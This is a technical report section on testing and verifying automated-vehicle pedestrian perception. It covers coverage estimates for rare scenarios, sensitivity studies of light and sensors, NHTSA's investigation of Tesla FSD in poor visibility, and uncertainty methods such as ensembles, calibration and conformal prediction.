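Suppose a team sorts 50,000 encounters with pedestrians into kinds, and 100 kinds occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 100/50,000 = 0.2 per cent, or one in 500. If another 40 kinds occur exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.15 to 0.25 per cent. At the estimated rate, a car that meets 200 pedestrians a day would encounter a new kind every two or three days.

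The method needs no assumption about how common the different kinds are, but its other assumptions are easy to violate:

- **Independence.** If the team counts video frames, one strange encounter may produce 30 almost identical images. Its kind then appears 30 times instead of once, and the estimate comes out too low.
- **The same conditions.** An estimate from summer driving in flat country does not apply to mountain roads in winter.
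- **A fixed definition of "kind".** The more finely the team divides the encounters, the more kinds occur only once. If it treats every encounter as unique, the estimate is 100 per cent.

Developers are also likely to recalculate the estimate as data arrive and stop when it looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence limit too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit that remains valid whenever testing stops. The method counts only new kinds of failure, which is more useful for a safety case than counting every new situation, because most new situations are harmless. The paper tests the method on artificial data and on records of AI systems that write software, so its performance on vision systems is unknown.

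### Estimates from driving data

Engineers in automated driving have more often used a related calculation, the coupon collector's problem, of how many cards one must buy to complete a set. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, add an imaginary unseen type to the known scenario types and calculate how many recordings it takes to see them all. If the unseen type makes up a share p of scenarios, the chance of missing it in S independent recordings is (1 − p)^S, so seeing it with 95 per cent probability takes about 3/p recordings. They ran simulations with four distributions, three of which they invented. The results are about 3,000 recordings for a type that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios and 30,000 for one in 10,000, if the known types are more common.

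This calculation gives an upper limit on the frequency of any single unseen type, but a safety case also needs the combined frequency of all unseen types. A thousand types that each occur once in 100,000 scenarios make up 1 per cent of all scenarios, yet a dataset that misses them all could still pass the test for types as common as one in 10,000. The Good–Turing method estimates this combined frequency directly.

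Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues applied the coupon calculation to highD in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025). They used a neural network to sort 9,841 motorway scenarios into categories, then calculated how many scenarios they would need to be 95 per cent confident of having seen every category that occurs at least once in 1,000 scenarios.

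| Number of categories | Scenarios needed | Are 9,841 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | Yes |
| 128 | 29,986 | No |
| 253 | 35,773 | No |

Whether the same data count as complete depends on how finely the network divides them. A single category that occurs only once could explain the jump, because its estimated frequency is 1 in 9,841, and three times 9,841 is about 29,500.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to real traffic. Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and staying in lane were about equally common, which is not the case on a motorway. Their network also assigns every scenario to the most similar existing category, even when the scenario is entirely new. Separately, they call the results approximations because they ran far fewer simulations than their formula required.

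Another approach is to plot how coverage grows as recordings accumulate, then extend the curve to estimate how complete the data are. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) estimates that a set of 13,599 scenarios from a public dataset is 81.52 per cent complete. This estimate describes each scenario only by the speeds at which road users enter and leave it. For a larger internal dataset of about 1.6 million trajectories, the curve-fitting did not converge.

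Finer categories have the same effect outside driving. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) divided 1,533 recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities, then into 78 categories by also distinguishing the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. With a still finer division, categories with fewer than five examples accounted for about 95 per cent of the data. Pal and colleagues present their method as Good–Turing, but they calculated the results from plain frequencies, which give unseen categories a probability of zero. The 95 per cent therefore measures how thinly the data cover known categories.

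An assessor should ask for the estimate at several levels of detail. The most relevant level is the coarsest at which the network performs about equally well on all scenes within each category. This is because dividing the categories further adds rare ones without separating easy scenes from hard ones.

### The heavy-tail objection

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, doubts that developers can find enough of the hazardous situations by driving, recording failures and fixing them. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argues that this process may never make a car acceptably safe if surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very many kinds of surprise are each rare but together make up much of the total.

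The invented example below compares two cars that are equally dangerous at the start. Each developer drives 3 million kilometres and then completely fixes every kind of hazard that occurred.

| | Few common hazards | Many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazardous situation | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 1 million km | 10 billion km |
| Hazardous events in the test | About 30 | About 30 |
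| Rate before the fixes | 10 per million km | 10 per million km |
| Rate after the fixes | 0.5 per million km | 9.997 per million km |

Both developers did the same work, but it barely reduced the rate for the one in the right-hand column, who would have to drive 30 billion kilometres to reduce it by 95 per cent. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards may be unaffordable, even when all the evidence about the known ones suggests that the car is safe.

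The developers can tell the two cases apart from their failure logs. In the left-hand case, only one or two of the ten kinds are likely to occur exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is about 5 per cent. In the right-hand case, nearly all 30 events are of different kinds, so the estimate is close to 100 per cent. A fixed test distance cannot replace this check. As Li and colleagues point out, a limit based only on the amount of testing would have to be 100 per cent, because the tail could always be heavy enough.

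Koopman presents the heavy tail as a possibility, and some systems will have heavier tails than others. The example also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of hazard. A network that learns to recognise a person carrying a disco ball may also get better at recognising people with ladders or balloons. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues instead that rare problems differ so much that solving one does not solve the others. Developers can test this by leaving some related situations out of training and checking whether the fix improves performance on them.

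One reply to the objection is to narrow the domain. BMW restricted its system to low-speed motorway traffic jams, which excluded junctions, school crossings and most pedestrians. Some surprises remain, such as a passenger getting out of a stopped car.

Developers can also give the car a fallback that works without recognising the situation, such as braking for any large object in its path, whatever its class. Fewer unknown situations would then lead to crashes, provided that some sensor still detects the object.

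The third reply is field monitoring, in which developers keep recording and fixing surprises after release. *Positive Trust Balance* describes it as essential alongside improvement during development. A large fleet finds rare hazards faster, but road users are exposed to them in the meantime. In the right-hand case above, a fleet that drove a billion kilometres would encounter about 10,000 hazardous events, and fixing their causes would lower the rate of such events by only about a tenth. Monitoring therefore cannot justify releasing a car unless the car's fallback already prevents most of these events from causing harm.

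### How far synthetic images count as coverage

Simulation is often the cheapest way to fill an empty cell in the table. Mobileye's *driving the long tail* recommends photorealistic simulation for making rare events more frequent in training data, though the company sells driving systems and so has a commercial interest in the matter. A simulated image's tags are right because the developer chose them, but the network works from pixels, and the simulator may render wet asphalt or camera noise unrealistically.

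Studies of the gap between simulation and reality have produced mixed results. In *Driving in the Matrix* (2017), Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues trained a car detector only on images from a video game. On real photographs from KITTI, it did better than the same detector trained on real images from another dataset. In *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), Tsai, Hung and colleagues found a large gap for the harder task of classifying every pixel. A network trained on game images scored 36.6 per cent on real street scenes, against 65.1 per cent for one trained on real images from the same dataset. Adapting the network with unlabelled real images raised its score only to 42.4 per cent.

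The different comparisons may explain part of the contrast, because there is also a gap between real images taken in different cities with different cameras. Simulators have also improved since then, so a developer needs new measurements for their own simulator and camera.

Both studies concern training. Before using simulated images as test evidence, a developer has to show that the network fails on the same scenes in simulation as in reality. Suppose the team stages 200 scenes on a track, recreates each one in the simulator, and finds that the network misses the pedestrian in 20 real scenes and 20 simulated ones. The miss rates are identical, but if only five scenes are missed in both versions, the simulation reproduced just a quarter of the real failures, and about two matches would be expected by chance.

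*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends validating a system on data from the actual acquisition chain, meaning the sensors and processing it will use in operation. The coverage table should therefore count real and synthetic recordings separately. If the network misses a simulated pedestrian, the developer has good reason to stage that scene on a track. Detecting a simulated pedestrian does not remove the need for the real test unless a paired comparison has shown that the simulator predicts real failures of that kind.

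## Measure the effect of scene conditions and sensors

A recording of a pedestrian at dusk can fill a gap in the coverage table but contain too little information for anyone to recognise the pedestrian. The amount of information that reaches the network depends on the combination of scene (F3) and sensor (F4). Fog that blocks a camera's view may hardly affect a radar, and a pedestrian 100 metres away may be clear through one lens but only a few grey pixels through another. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of both factors with the sensors that the car will carry.

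Engineers need to measure the detection range. Czarnecki and Salay want the specification to give one for each kind of scenario, with limits on uncertainty and delay. Engineers can test a statement such as "70 metres by day, 40 metres on a dimly lit road" and use it to set the car's speed.

### Describe the scene in numbers

Nobody can directly measure how hard a scene is to perceive, so developers use proxies. The six proxies in the table come from Czarnecki's slides, which don't give units for them.

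| Stand-in | Typical unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Metres | A child at 50 metres is harder to see than an adult |
| Size in the image | Height in pixels | Whether those pixels are sharp |
| Occlusion | Share of the body hidden | Which part: hidden legs and a hidden head differ |
| Light | Lux at the pedestrian | Glare, and the contrast between clothing and background |
| Visibility | Metres | Uneven fog, and water on the lens |
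| Clutter | Number of objects nearby | Whether they resemble a person |

Visibility is the easiest of these to relate to what a camera records. Meteorologists commonly define it as the distance at which the contrast between a dark object and the sky behind it falls to 5 per cent of its original value. In even fog with visibility V, the contrast at distance Z is about

C(Z) = C₀ · e^(−3Z/V)

where C₀ is the contrast without fog. If V is 100 metres, about 41 per cent of the contrast remains at 30 metres and 5 per cent at 100 metres. A camera with more pixels would draw the distant pedestrian larger, but just as faint.

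### Work out how many pixels a pedestrian fills

Consider a camera whose image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle of 60 degrees. With an ideal lens, its focal length, expressed in pixels, is

f = (1,920 / 2) / tan 30° ≈ 1,663

A person of height H at distance Z then appears f·H/Z pixels tall. Halving the resolution in both directions halves this height and leaves a quarter of the pixels.

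| | 1,920 pixels wide | 960 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (1.7 m) at 30 m | 94 pixels tall | 47 |
| Adult at 100 m | 28 | 14 |
| Child (1 m) at 30 m | 55 | 28 |
| Child at 100 m | 17 | 8 |

Suppose tests show that the network detects people reliably once they are 40 pixels tall. An adult is that tall in the sharper camera's image at 71 metres and in the coarser camera's at 35 metres. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop within 71 metres from about 95 kilometres an hour and within 35 metres from about 64. For the child, the speeds are about 70 and 47 kilometres an hour.

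Czarnecki and Salay consider six sensor properties important: type, range, resolution, noise, calibration and placement. Improving one often worsens another. A 120-degree lens on the same camera would show more of the pavement on each side, but people near the centre of the image would be a third as tall. A longer exposure reduces noise at night but blurs movement. With an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, someone crossing the road at 1.5 metres per second moves 5 centimetres, or about 3 pixels at a distance of 30 metres.

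Small calibration errors can matter even when the image looks perfect. Some systems estimate a person's distance from where their feet meet the road, assuming the road is flat. For a camera 1.4 metres above the ground, an unnoticed tilt of 0.1 degrees, about 3 pixels, shifts an estimate of 30 metres by just over a metre. An estimate of 100 metres becomes 89 or 114 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. Czarnecki's slides include an example requirement to know the distance to the vehicle in front to within 25 centimetres. At 30 metres, this method would meet that requirement only if the tilt error stayed below about 0.02 degrees, or less than one pixel.

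### Search for disturbances with CV-HAZOP

Developers must first decide which disturbances to test. Chemical engineers face a similar problem and use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They take each quantity in a plant's process, such as the flow through a pipe, and combine it with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, they ask what could cause it and what would happen next.

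In 2015 Oliver Zendel and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision and called it CV-HAZOP. They follow the light from its source through the air to the objects, then into the camera's optics and electronics, and then to the algorithm. Analysts apply the guide words to the parameters of each stage. The entries below illustrate the method.

| Stage | Parameter and guide word | Possible meaning | Possible effect on perception |
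|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Brightness, "more" | Low sun shines into the lens | The pedestrian disappears in the glare |
| Air | Transparency, "less" | Fog, smoke or dust | Contrast falls with distance |
| Object | Surface, "as well as" | Dark clothes with reflective strips | Bright bands replace the human outline |
| Optics | Clear area, "part of" | A raindrop covers part of the lens | One region of the image blurs |
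| Electronics | Exposure time, "more" | The camera compensates for darkness | Moving people smear |

The guide words make analysts consider combinations they would otherwise miss, such as a pedestrian who is hard to detect because part of them is too bright. But the method cannot show how often a disturbance occurs or how much it harms a particular network. Its results also depend on the analysts, since the guide word "part of" only leads to a raindrop being listed if one of them thinks of it. Developers therefore use the list to choose what to measure.

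### Vary one factor and hold the rest

Czarnecki and Salay call for sensitivity studies of sensor properties, carried out with the trained model. The model matters because two networks can react differently to the same noise. The same procedure works for the scene:

1. Choose one factor and a range of values that extends slightly beyond the operational design domain.
2. Fix everything else, including the person's distance, clothing and posture, the background and the camera settings.
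3. Record or simulate the same set of scenes at each value.
4. Run the network without retraining it. Plot its miss rate against the factor, along with the uncertainty that the network itself reports.
5. Find the value at which the upper confidence limit of the miss rate rises above the requirement.
6. Change one of the fixed conditions and repeat the study.

Suppose a requirement allows the network to miss 10 per cent of pedestrians. The team stages 300 independent scenes with a pedestrian 40 metres away and dims the lights in steps, with these invented results:

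| Light at the pedestrian | Missed, of 300 | Miss rate | Upper 95% limit | Average chance of error the network reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lux | 6 | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 20 lux | 9 | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| 10 lux | 18 | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| 5 lux | 39 | 13% | 17% | 6% |
| 2 lux | 90 | 30% | 35% | 8% |

The network meets the requirement down to 10 lux and fails it at 5, so the team should add measurements in between. The network also underestimates its chance of error at 2 lux. It misses nearly a third of the pedestrians, but its average estimated chance of error (last column) is 8 per cent, because it gives a very low probability that a person is present for most of those it misses. A car that slowed down only when the network's estimated uncertainty was high would often not slow down in the dark.

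The limit of 10 lux applies only at 40 metres. At 20 metres the pedestrian is twice as tall in the image, and the network might detect them at 5 lux. Repeating the study at several distances gives a detection range for each level of light, but it multiplies the work, and the team cannot test every combination on its list. It can start with pairs of conditions that have a physical reason to interact, such as light and distance, or low sun and a dirty windscreen.

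Engineers can often measure the effect of the sensor using existing recordings. They can lower the resolution, add noise or shift the image by a few pixels, then run the network on the altered images. Software can't add detail that the camera never captured, so testing a better sensor requires new recordings.

### The Waterloo experiments and later work

On real roads, conditions change together. Rain comes with clouds, puddles and different traffic, so a higher miss rate in the rain does not show which of them caused it. *ProcSy* (Khan, Phan and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to generate large numbers of synthetic street scenes in which an experimenter can change one condition and keep everything else the same. Their group at the University of Waterloo used such scenes to study networks that assign a class to every pixel. Czarnecki's slides describe experiments on how rain, clouds and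 puddles affect a network's estimate of the uncertainty in its output.

A second Waterloo paper, *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Synthetic Data* (2019) by Phan and others, examined occlusion and distance. Its experiments included networks trained on 500, 3,000, 8,000 and 13,100 images. Comparing them helps an engineer choose a remedy. If the error at long range shrinks as the training set grows, more data will help, but if it stays the same, the camera may not be capturing enough information.

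Phan and colleagues found that accuracy and estimated uncertainty changed with the scene conditions broadly as expected. But the estimated aleatoric uncertainty, the part that more data should not remove, fell when they added training images. An estimate that the uncertainty is aleatoric is therefore not enough reason to order a new camera. Retraining on more data and measuring again is a better test.

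All of this evidence comes from synthetic scenes. In *Synscapes*, Wrenninge and Unger (2018) took networks trained on real images and ran them on synthetic ones. They call the networks' behaviour on the synthetic images a key factor in judging whether a simulation is equivalent to reality. A fog limit measured in a simulator is provisional until the team has checked it in real fog.

The result of a sensitivity study also depends on which miss rate counts as a failure. A team can base that rate on human performance, as Hu and colleagues did. A sensitivity study tests only selected levels of a disturbance. Ghalan and colleagues calculated steering limits that cover the levels in between, but only for lane keeping in a simulator.

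### Evidence from the road

Reflective clothing makes people easier for drivers to see at night, but in tests published in 2025 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, some cars' automatic braking failed to respond to a pedestrian dummy wearing it. One plausible explanation is that the bright strips no longer look like part of a person. A sensitivity study that varied only the lux level would miss this failure, because reflective clothing doesn't change the amount of light falling on the pedestrian.

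American rules will require pedestrian braking to work in darkness as well as daylight, but carmakers are not ready. Land Line, in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is moving the deadline for most new cars from September 2029 to September 2031. The magazine also reports that truck drivers told regulators their automatic brakes had engaged needlessly in response to the shadows of overpasses. The shadows are the drivers' own explanation. Many such systems rely on radar, which does not detect shadows, so the brakes may have reacted to the bridge itself.

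The most detailed public case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives the car while a human is supposed to watch the road. FSD uses only cameras to perceive the road ahead. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the camera images have become too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) describes the analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

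In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only just before impact. In Tesla's answers, NHTSA found more crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to NHTSA's report closing the preliminary evaluation (2026), Tesla has publicly claimed a "photon-counting" capability that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Tesla started developing an update in June 2024, and by its own analysis the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

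The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, so there may have been more. NHTSA has since requested FSD's monthly mileage, but not its mileage in fog or glare, which is needed to calculate how much these conditions raise the risk. The drivers were also supposed to intervene, so the crashes reflect failures of supervision as well as perception.

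In July 2026 the regulator NHTSA asked Tesla for measurements much like those from a sensitivity study (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects, and how accurately FSD measures relative speed, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must state the associated parameters, such as visibility range. NHTSA also asked how long the software takes to detect an obscured view and alert the driver, and which conditions the software cannot recognise.

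The request defines reduced visibility by what the car "cannot clear". A footnote explains that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may overcome darkness. So the same weather can count as reduced visibility for one car but not for another, depending on how each is equipped.

Reducing false alarms can increase misses, so NHTSA also asked Tesla which changes it had made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they had altered the rate of missed detections. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer because the company needed more time to compile the studies supporting the changes. The investigation was still open when Digital Trends, in *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), reported another Tesla crash, which happened on 13 October.

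### When a condition fails the requirement

If the network misses too many pedestrians below 10 lux, and more training data does not help, the developer can improve the sensors, exclude dark roads from the operational design domain, or make the car drive more slowly there.

**Better sensors** help only if they supply the missing information. A higher-resolution camera extends detection range on a clear day but restores little of the contrast lost in fog. A thermal camera can reveal a pedestrian in the dark, though less clearly on a warm evening when the background is nearly as warm as the pedestrian. Any new sensor also changes the network's input, so the developer has to gather new data, retrain the network and repeat the sensitivity study.

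**Narrowing the domain** costs less in hardware, but the car must detect when it is about to leave that domain. A map can mark unlit roads in advance, whereas fog banks and low sun can appear within seconds, and the Tesla crashes show how little time remains if the software detects them late. A developer who excludes such conditions must therefore also test how reliably and how early the car detects them.

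**Slower driving** reduces the detection range a car needs. With the same half-second delay and braking as before, a car that detects pedestrians at 40 metres can stop in time from about 69 kilometres an hour. At 20 metres, the limit is about 46. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the limits fall to about 58 and 39. Driving at 39 kilometres an hour may be acceptable in a town, but on a fast rural road a car going that slowly could be hit from behind, and the developer would have to count those collisions too.

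## Estimate model uncertainty and detect unfamiliar inputs

A sensitivity study gives the average miss rate under tested conditions, such as 10 lux at 40 metres. On the road, the car also needs a warning when the network's output for the current image may be wrong, and that image has no label to check against. Uncertainty about the image includes model uncertainty (F6), which concerns what the network has learned, and operational-domain uncertainty (F7), which concerns whether the conditions of use match those of development.

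Engineers use many of the same signals to estimate model uncertainty and to detect unfamiliar inputs, because a network has usually learned least about inputs unlike its training data. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation*, for example, suggests using estimates of model uncertainty to detect structurally new data. But uncertainty and unfamiliarity don't always occur together. A network can be uncertain about a half-hidden pedestrian in a familiar street, or give a confident wrong answer about an object missing from its training data.

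### Compare several networks on one image

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, such as 95 per cent for "pedestrian". That number does not show whether another network, trained equally well on the same data, would give a similar probability. To check, developers can train several networks from different random starting values (a deep ensemble), run them all on each image and compare the outputs.

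Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on a few of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in the Monte Carlo version they leave it on and run the same image through the network many times. Each pass uses a different set of neurons, so the outputs vary.

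Engineers measure the doubt in a set of probabilities by its entropy:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

With two classes, the entropy is 0 bits if one class has a probability of 100 per cent, and 1 bit if both have 50 per cent. For M networks with outputs p₁ to p_M and an average output p̄, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) · Σ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the predictive entropy, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average doubt within each network. The remainder I is the mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree. Here are three cases with two networks:

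| | Probability of "pedestrian" from A and B | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | 50%, 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Sure, but opposed | 99%, 1% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Both sure | 99%, 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The first two rows both average 50 per cent, but the remedies differ. If both networks are unsure, the image may contain too little information. If they contradict each other, the training data probably didn't determine the answer, and more examples of that kind should help. Czarnecki and Salay likewise treat a low-confidence detection as a sign of a possible weakness, which developers should diagnose and then address by adding data or changing the type of model.

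The last row is the dangerous case if the answer is wrong. Two networks trained on the same faulty labels can make the same mistake with the same confidence, and the mutual information will be zero. Agreement between networks is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is right, although disagreement is evidence of a problem.

Engineers can split the variance of distances and box positions in the same way. If one network puts a pedestrian at 28 metres and the other at 32, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the average of their variances is 1 and their disagreement adds 4. The total variance is 5, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres.

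Model uncertainty and noise in the data are easy to mix up. Gautam, Gheraibia and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied Monte Carlo dropout to German traffic signs, switching off 20 per cent of the neurons in each pass. As they describe it, they took the entropy of the averaged output as the model uncertainty and added a separate estimate of the noise in the data. But the entropy of the average already includes the uncertainty within each pass, so the sum counts some of it twice. They then fitted a curve that converts the sum into a probability of being correct. This may compensate for the double counting, but the result no longer shows whether more data would help.

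Both methods also take time. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, 20 passes in sequence take 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 5 metres. Gautam and colleagues suggest splitting the passes across several processors.

### Calibrate the stated confidence

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 95 per cent of detections with a confidence of 95 per cent should be correct. Developers check this with a reliability table, which groups labelled detections by confidence. In this invented example, a tenth of the detections in each group come from night scenes.

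| Average confidence | Detections | Correct overall | Correct by day | Correct at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,000 | 55% | 58% | 28% |
| 75% | 2,000 | 75% | 78% | 48% |
| 95% | 7,000 | 95% | 97% | 77% |

The detector is perfectly calibrated overall, but at night 23 per cent of its most confident detections are wrong, rather than the 5 per cent their confidence implies. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of detections that are correct. It is zero for the whole table and about 21 percentage points for the night scenes alone.

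The overall figure can also become inaccurate when conditions change. If the same cars moved to a place where half of all detections occur at night, only 87 per cent of the most confident detections would be correct, even with the same network.

If the raw scores fail the check, developers can correct them with labelled data kept out of training. One common method, isotonic regression, fits a non-decreasing curve from the score to the observed share of correct detections. With enough data, developers can fit separate curves for day and night.

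A well-calibrated score can still be useless as a warning. A detector that is right 90 per cent of the time and always outputs 90 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for every image, doubtful or not. The table also contains only detections, so it omits any pedestrian the network missed completely.

### Enlarge the box until it covers the object

Conformal prediction adds a margin to the output of a finished model, with a statistical guarantee that holds whatever the model's internal design. For the boxes that an object detector draws, it works as follows:

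1. Collect a calibration set of labelled objects that played no part in training, and match each one to the detector's box.
2. For each side of each box, calculate a score: how many pixels the true box extends beyond the predicted one. The score is negative if the prediction was already large enough.
3. Choose the permitted failure rate α and divide it by four, because any of the four sides can fail.
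4. Sort the n scores for each side and take the one at rank (n + 1)·(1 − α/4), rounded up.
5. Move each side of every new box outwards by the score for that side.

With 999 calibration objects and α = 10 per cent, the rank is 1,000 × 0.975 = 975. If the 975th smallest score for the left side is 12 pixels, the left side of every new box moves 12 pixels outwards. The enlarged box contains the whole object with at least 90 per cent probability.

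If the new object comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 97.5 per cent chance of being among the lowest 975. Each side fails at most 2.5 per cent of the time, so the chance that one or more of the four sides fail is at most 10 per cent.

The proof requires the old and new objects to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not matter statistically. A calibration set from summer is not exchangeable with objects seen in winter. Thirty frames of the same pedestrian do not count as 30 separate calibration objects.

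Even when the condition holds, the 90 per cent is an average. If a tenth of the objects appear at night, the boxes could cover 95 per cent of objects by day and only 45 per cent at night. Developers can calibrate separately for each class or operating condition, but then they need enough objects in each.

Engineers have tested the method on runway detection for vision-based landing. A detector first draws a box around the runway, the software crops the image to that box, and a second stage locates the runway's corners to work out the aircraft's position. If the box cuts off a corner, the second stage performs worse. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that two standard detectors had an average precision of 97 and 98 per cent on this task. When they also required the box to contain the entire runway,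 the scores fell to about 1 per cent.

They then applied conformal margins with a target of 70 per cent. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74 to 77 per cent of cases, and the average margin was 7 to 12 pixels. The guarantee held, but about a quarter of the boxes still cut off part of the runway, which is far too many for landing an aircraft.

To guarantee a much stricter failure rate, such as the 2 in 10,000 that Pai derived for missed signs, developers would need at least 19,999 independent calibration objects. With fewer, the rank in step 4 would exceed the number of scores. With exactly that many, each margin would equal the largest error in the set, so one bad label could enlarge every box.

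Stricter coverage targets also make the boxes less informative. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) compared fixed margins with margins that grow with the network's uncertainty estimate for each box. They set α for each side instead of the whole box, so their α of 0.1 guarantees only 60 per cent coverage. On the KITTI driving dataset, raising this guarantee to 80 per cent increased the actual coverage with fixed margins from 77 to 88 per cent, but reduced the average overlap between the enlarged and true boxes (their shared area divided by the total area they cover) from 68 to 59 per cent. Margins adjusted for uncertainty also reached 88 per cent coverage at the stricter setting, with an average overlap of 70 per cent.

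To study a change of conditions, Ries and colleagues also took a detector trained on one dataset and ran it on another, CODA. Coverage stayed above the guaranteed 60 per cent, but they appear to have calibrated the margins on CODA as well, so the calibration and test objects remained exchangeable. The experiment shows that a developer can recalibrate an existing detector for new conditions. It does not test what happens when conditions change after calibration, as when a car drives into fog.

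*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) also adapts the margin to each box, using properties such as the box's size and distance from the edge of the image. It reports intervals 51 pixels wide instead of 102, at the same 90 per cent coverage.

All these margins apply only to objects that the detector has found. Researchers working on railway signals have extended the method to misses. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, corrected the height and width of boxes in images taken from the train driver's position. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, also set the confidence cut-off below which the system ignores a detection. For each calibration image, they calculate a loss between 0 and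 1, which could be the share of objects missed. They then choose the cut-off so that

(sum of the losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the new image. With 999 images and α = 10 per cent, the losses may add up to at most 99. If the system uses the highest cut-off that meets this limit, the expected loss on a new image is at most 10 per cent.

The theory assumes that the loss falls to zero at the most cautious setting. A developer has to check this, because lowering the cut-off cannot recover a pedestrian for whom the detector produced no box at any confidence. The result is also an average, so the permitted misses could all occur in the dark.

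### Estimate uncertainty from outside the network

The uncertainty wrapper from Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, uses facts about the situation, such as rain, darkness or the car's location, to estimate the probability that a network's current answer is wrong. Kläs and Sembach introduced the wrapper in 2019. It is added to a finished network, which it treats as a black box.

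A "scope" model first checks whether the network is being used where its developers intended, for example by using the car's location. Fraunhofer IESE also describes checking this by measuring the statistical distance between current inputs and the training data. A decision tree then sorts the input by questions such as "Is it dark?" and "Is the lens steamed up?". Each branch ends in a group of similar situations, and the developers use calibration data to count the network's errors in each group.

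The wrapper reports an upper limit on the error rate instead of the observed rate. Suppose a group contains 1,000 independent images and the network misread five. The observed rate is 0.5 per cent, but the upper limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 1.6 per cent.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested an uncertainty wrapper on series of ten traffic-sign images. They added nine kinds of disturbance, such as rain, haze and dirt on the lens, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. The network misread 7.9 per cent of single images. Taking a majority vote over the images so far lowered the error rate to 3.7 per cent by the tenth image.

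They then compared ways to estimate the uncertainty of the vote. The simplest is to multiply the uncertainties of the single images, so three images with a 10 per cent chance of error each would give 0.1 per cent. These estimates were far too low, because a dirty lens affects every image in the series, as it would Pai's 12 images of one sign. A wrapper that also used the history of the series, such as how often the outputs agreed, gave much better estimates. For 66 per cent of the cases, it put the chance of error at no more than 0.72 per cent, with a stated confidence of 99.9 per cent.

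That confidence is probably too high. The calibration images came from only 392 series, and Groß and colleagues altered each series in 28 ways. If only separate series count as independent, even 392 series without an error would give an upper limit of about 1.7 per cent on the error rate. The wrapper did not underestimate the error rate on the test series, but those images had the same kinds of artificial disturbance as the calibration images. The study also left out the scope model, so it covers F6 better than F7.

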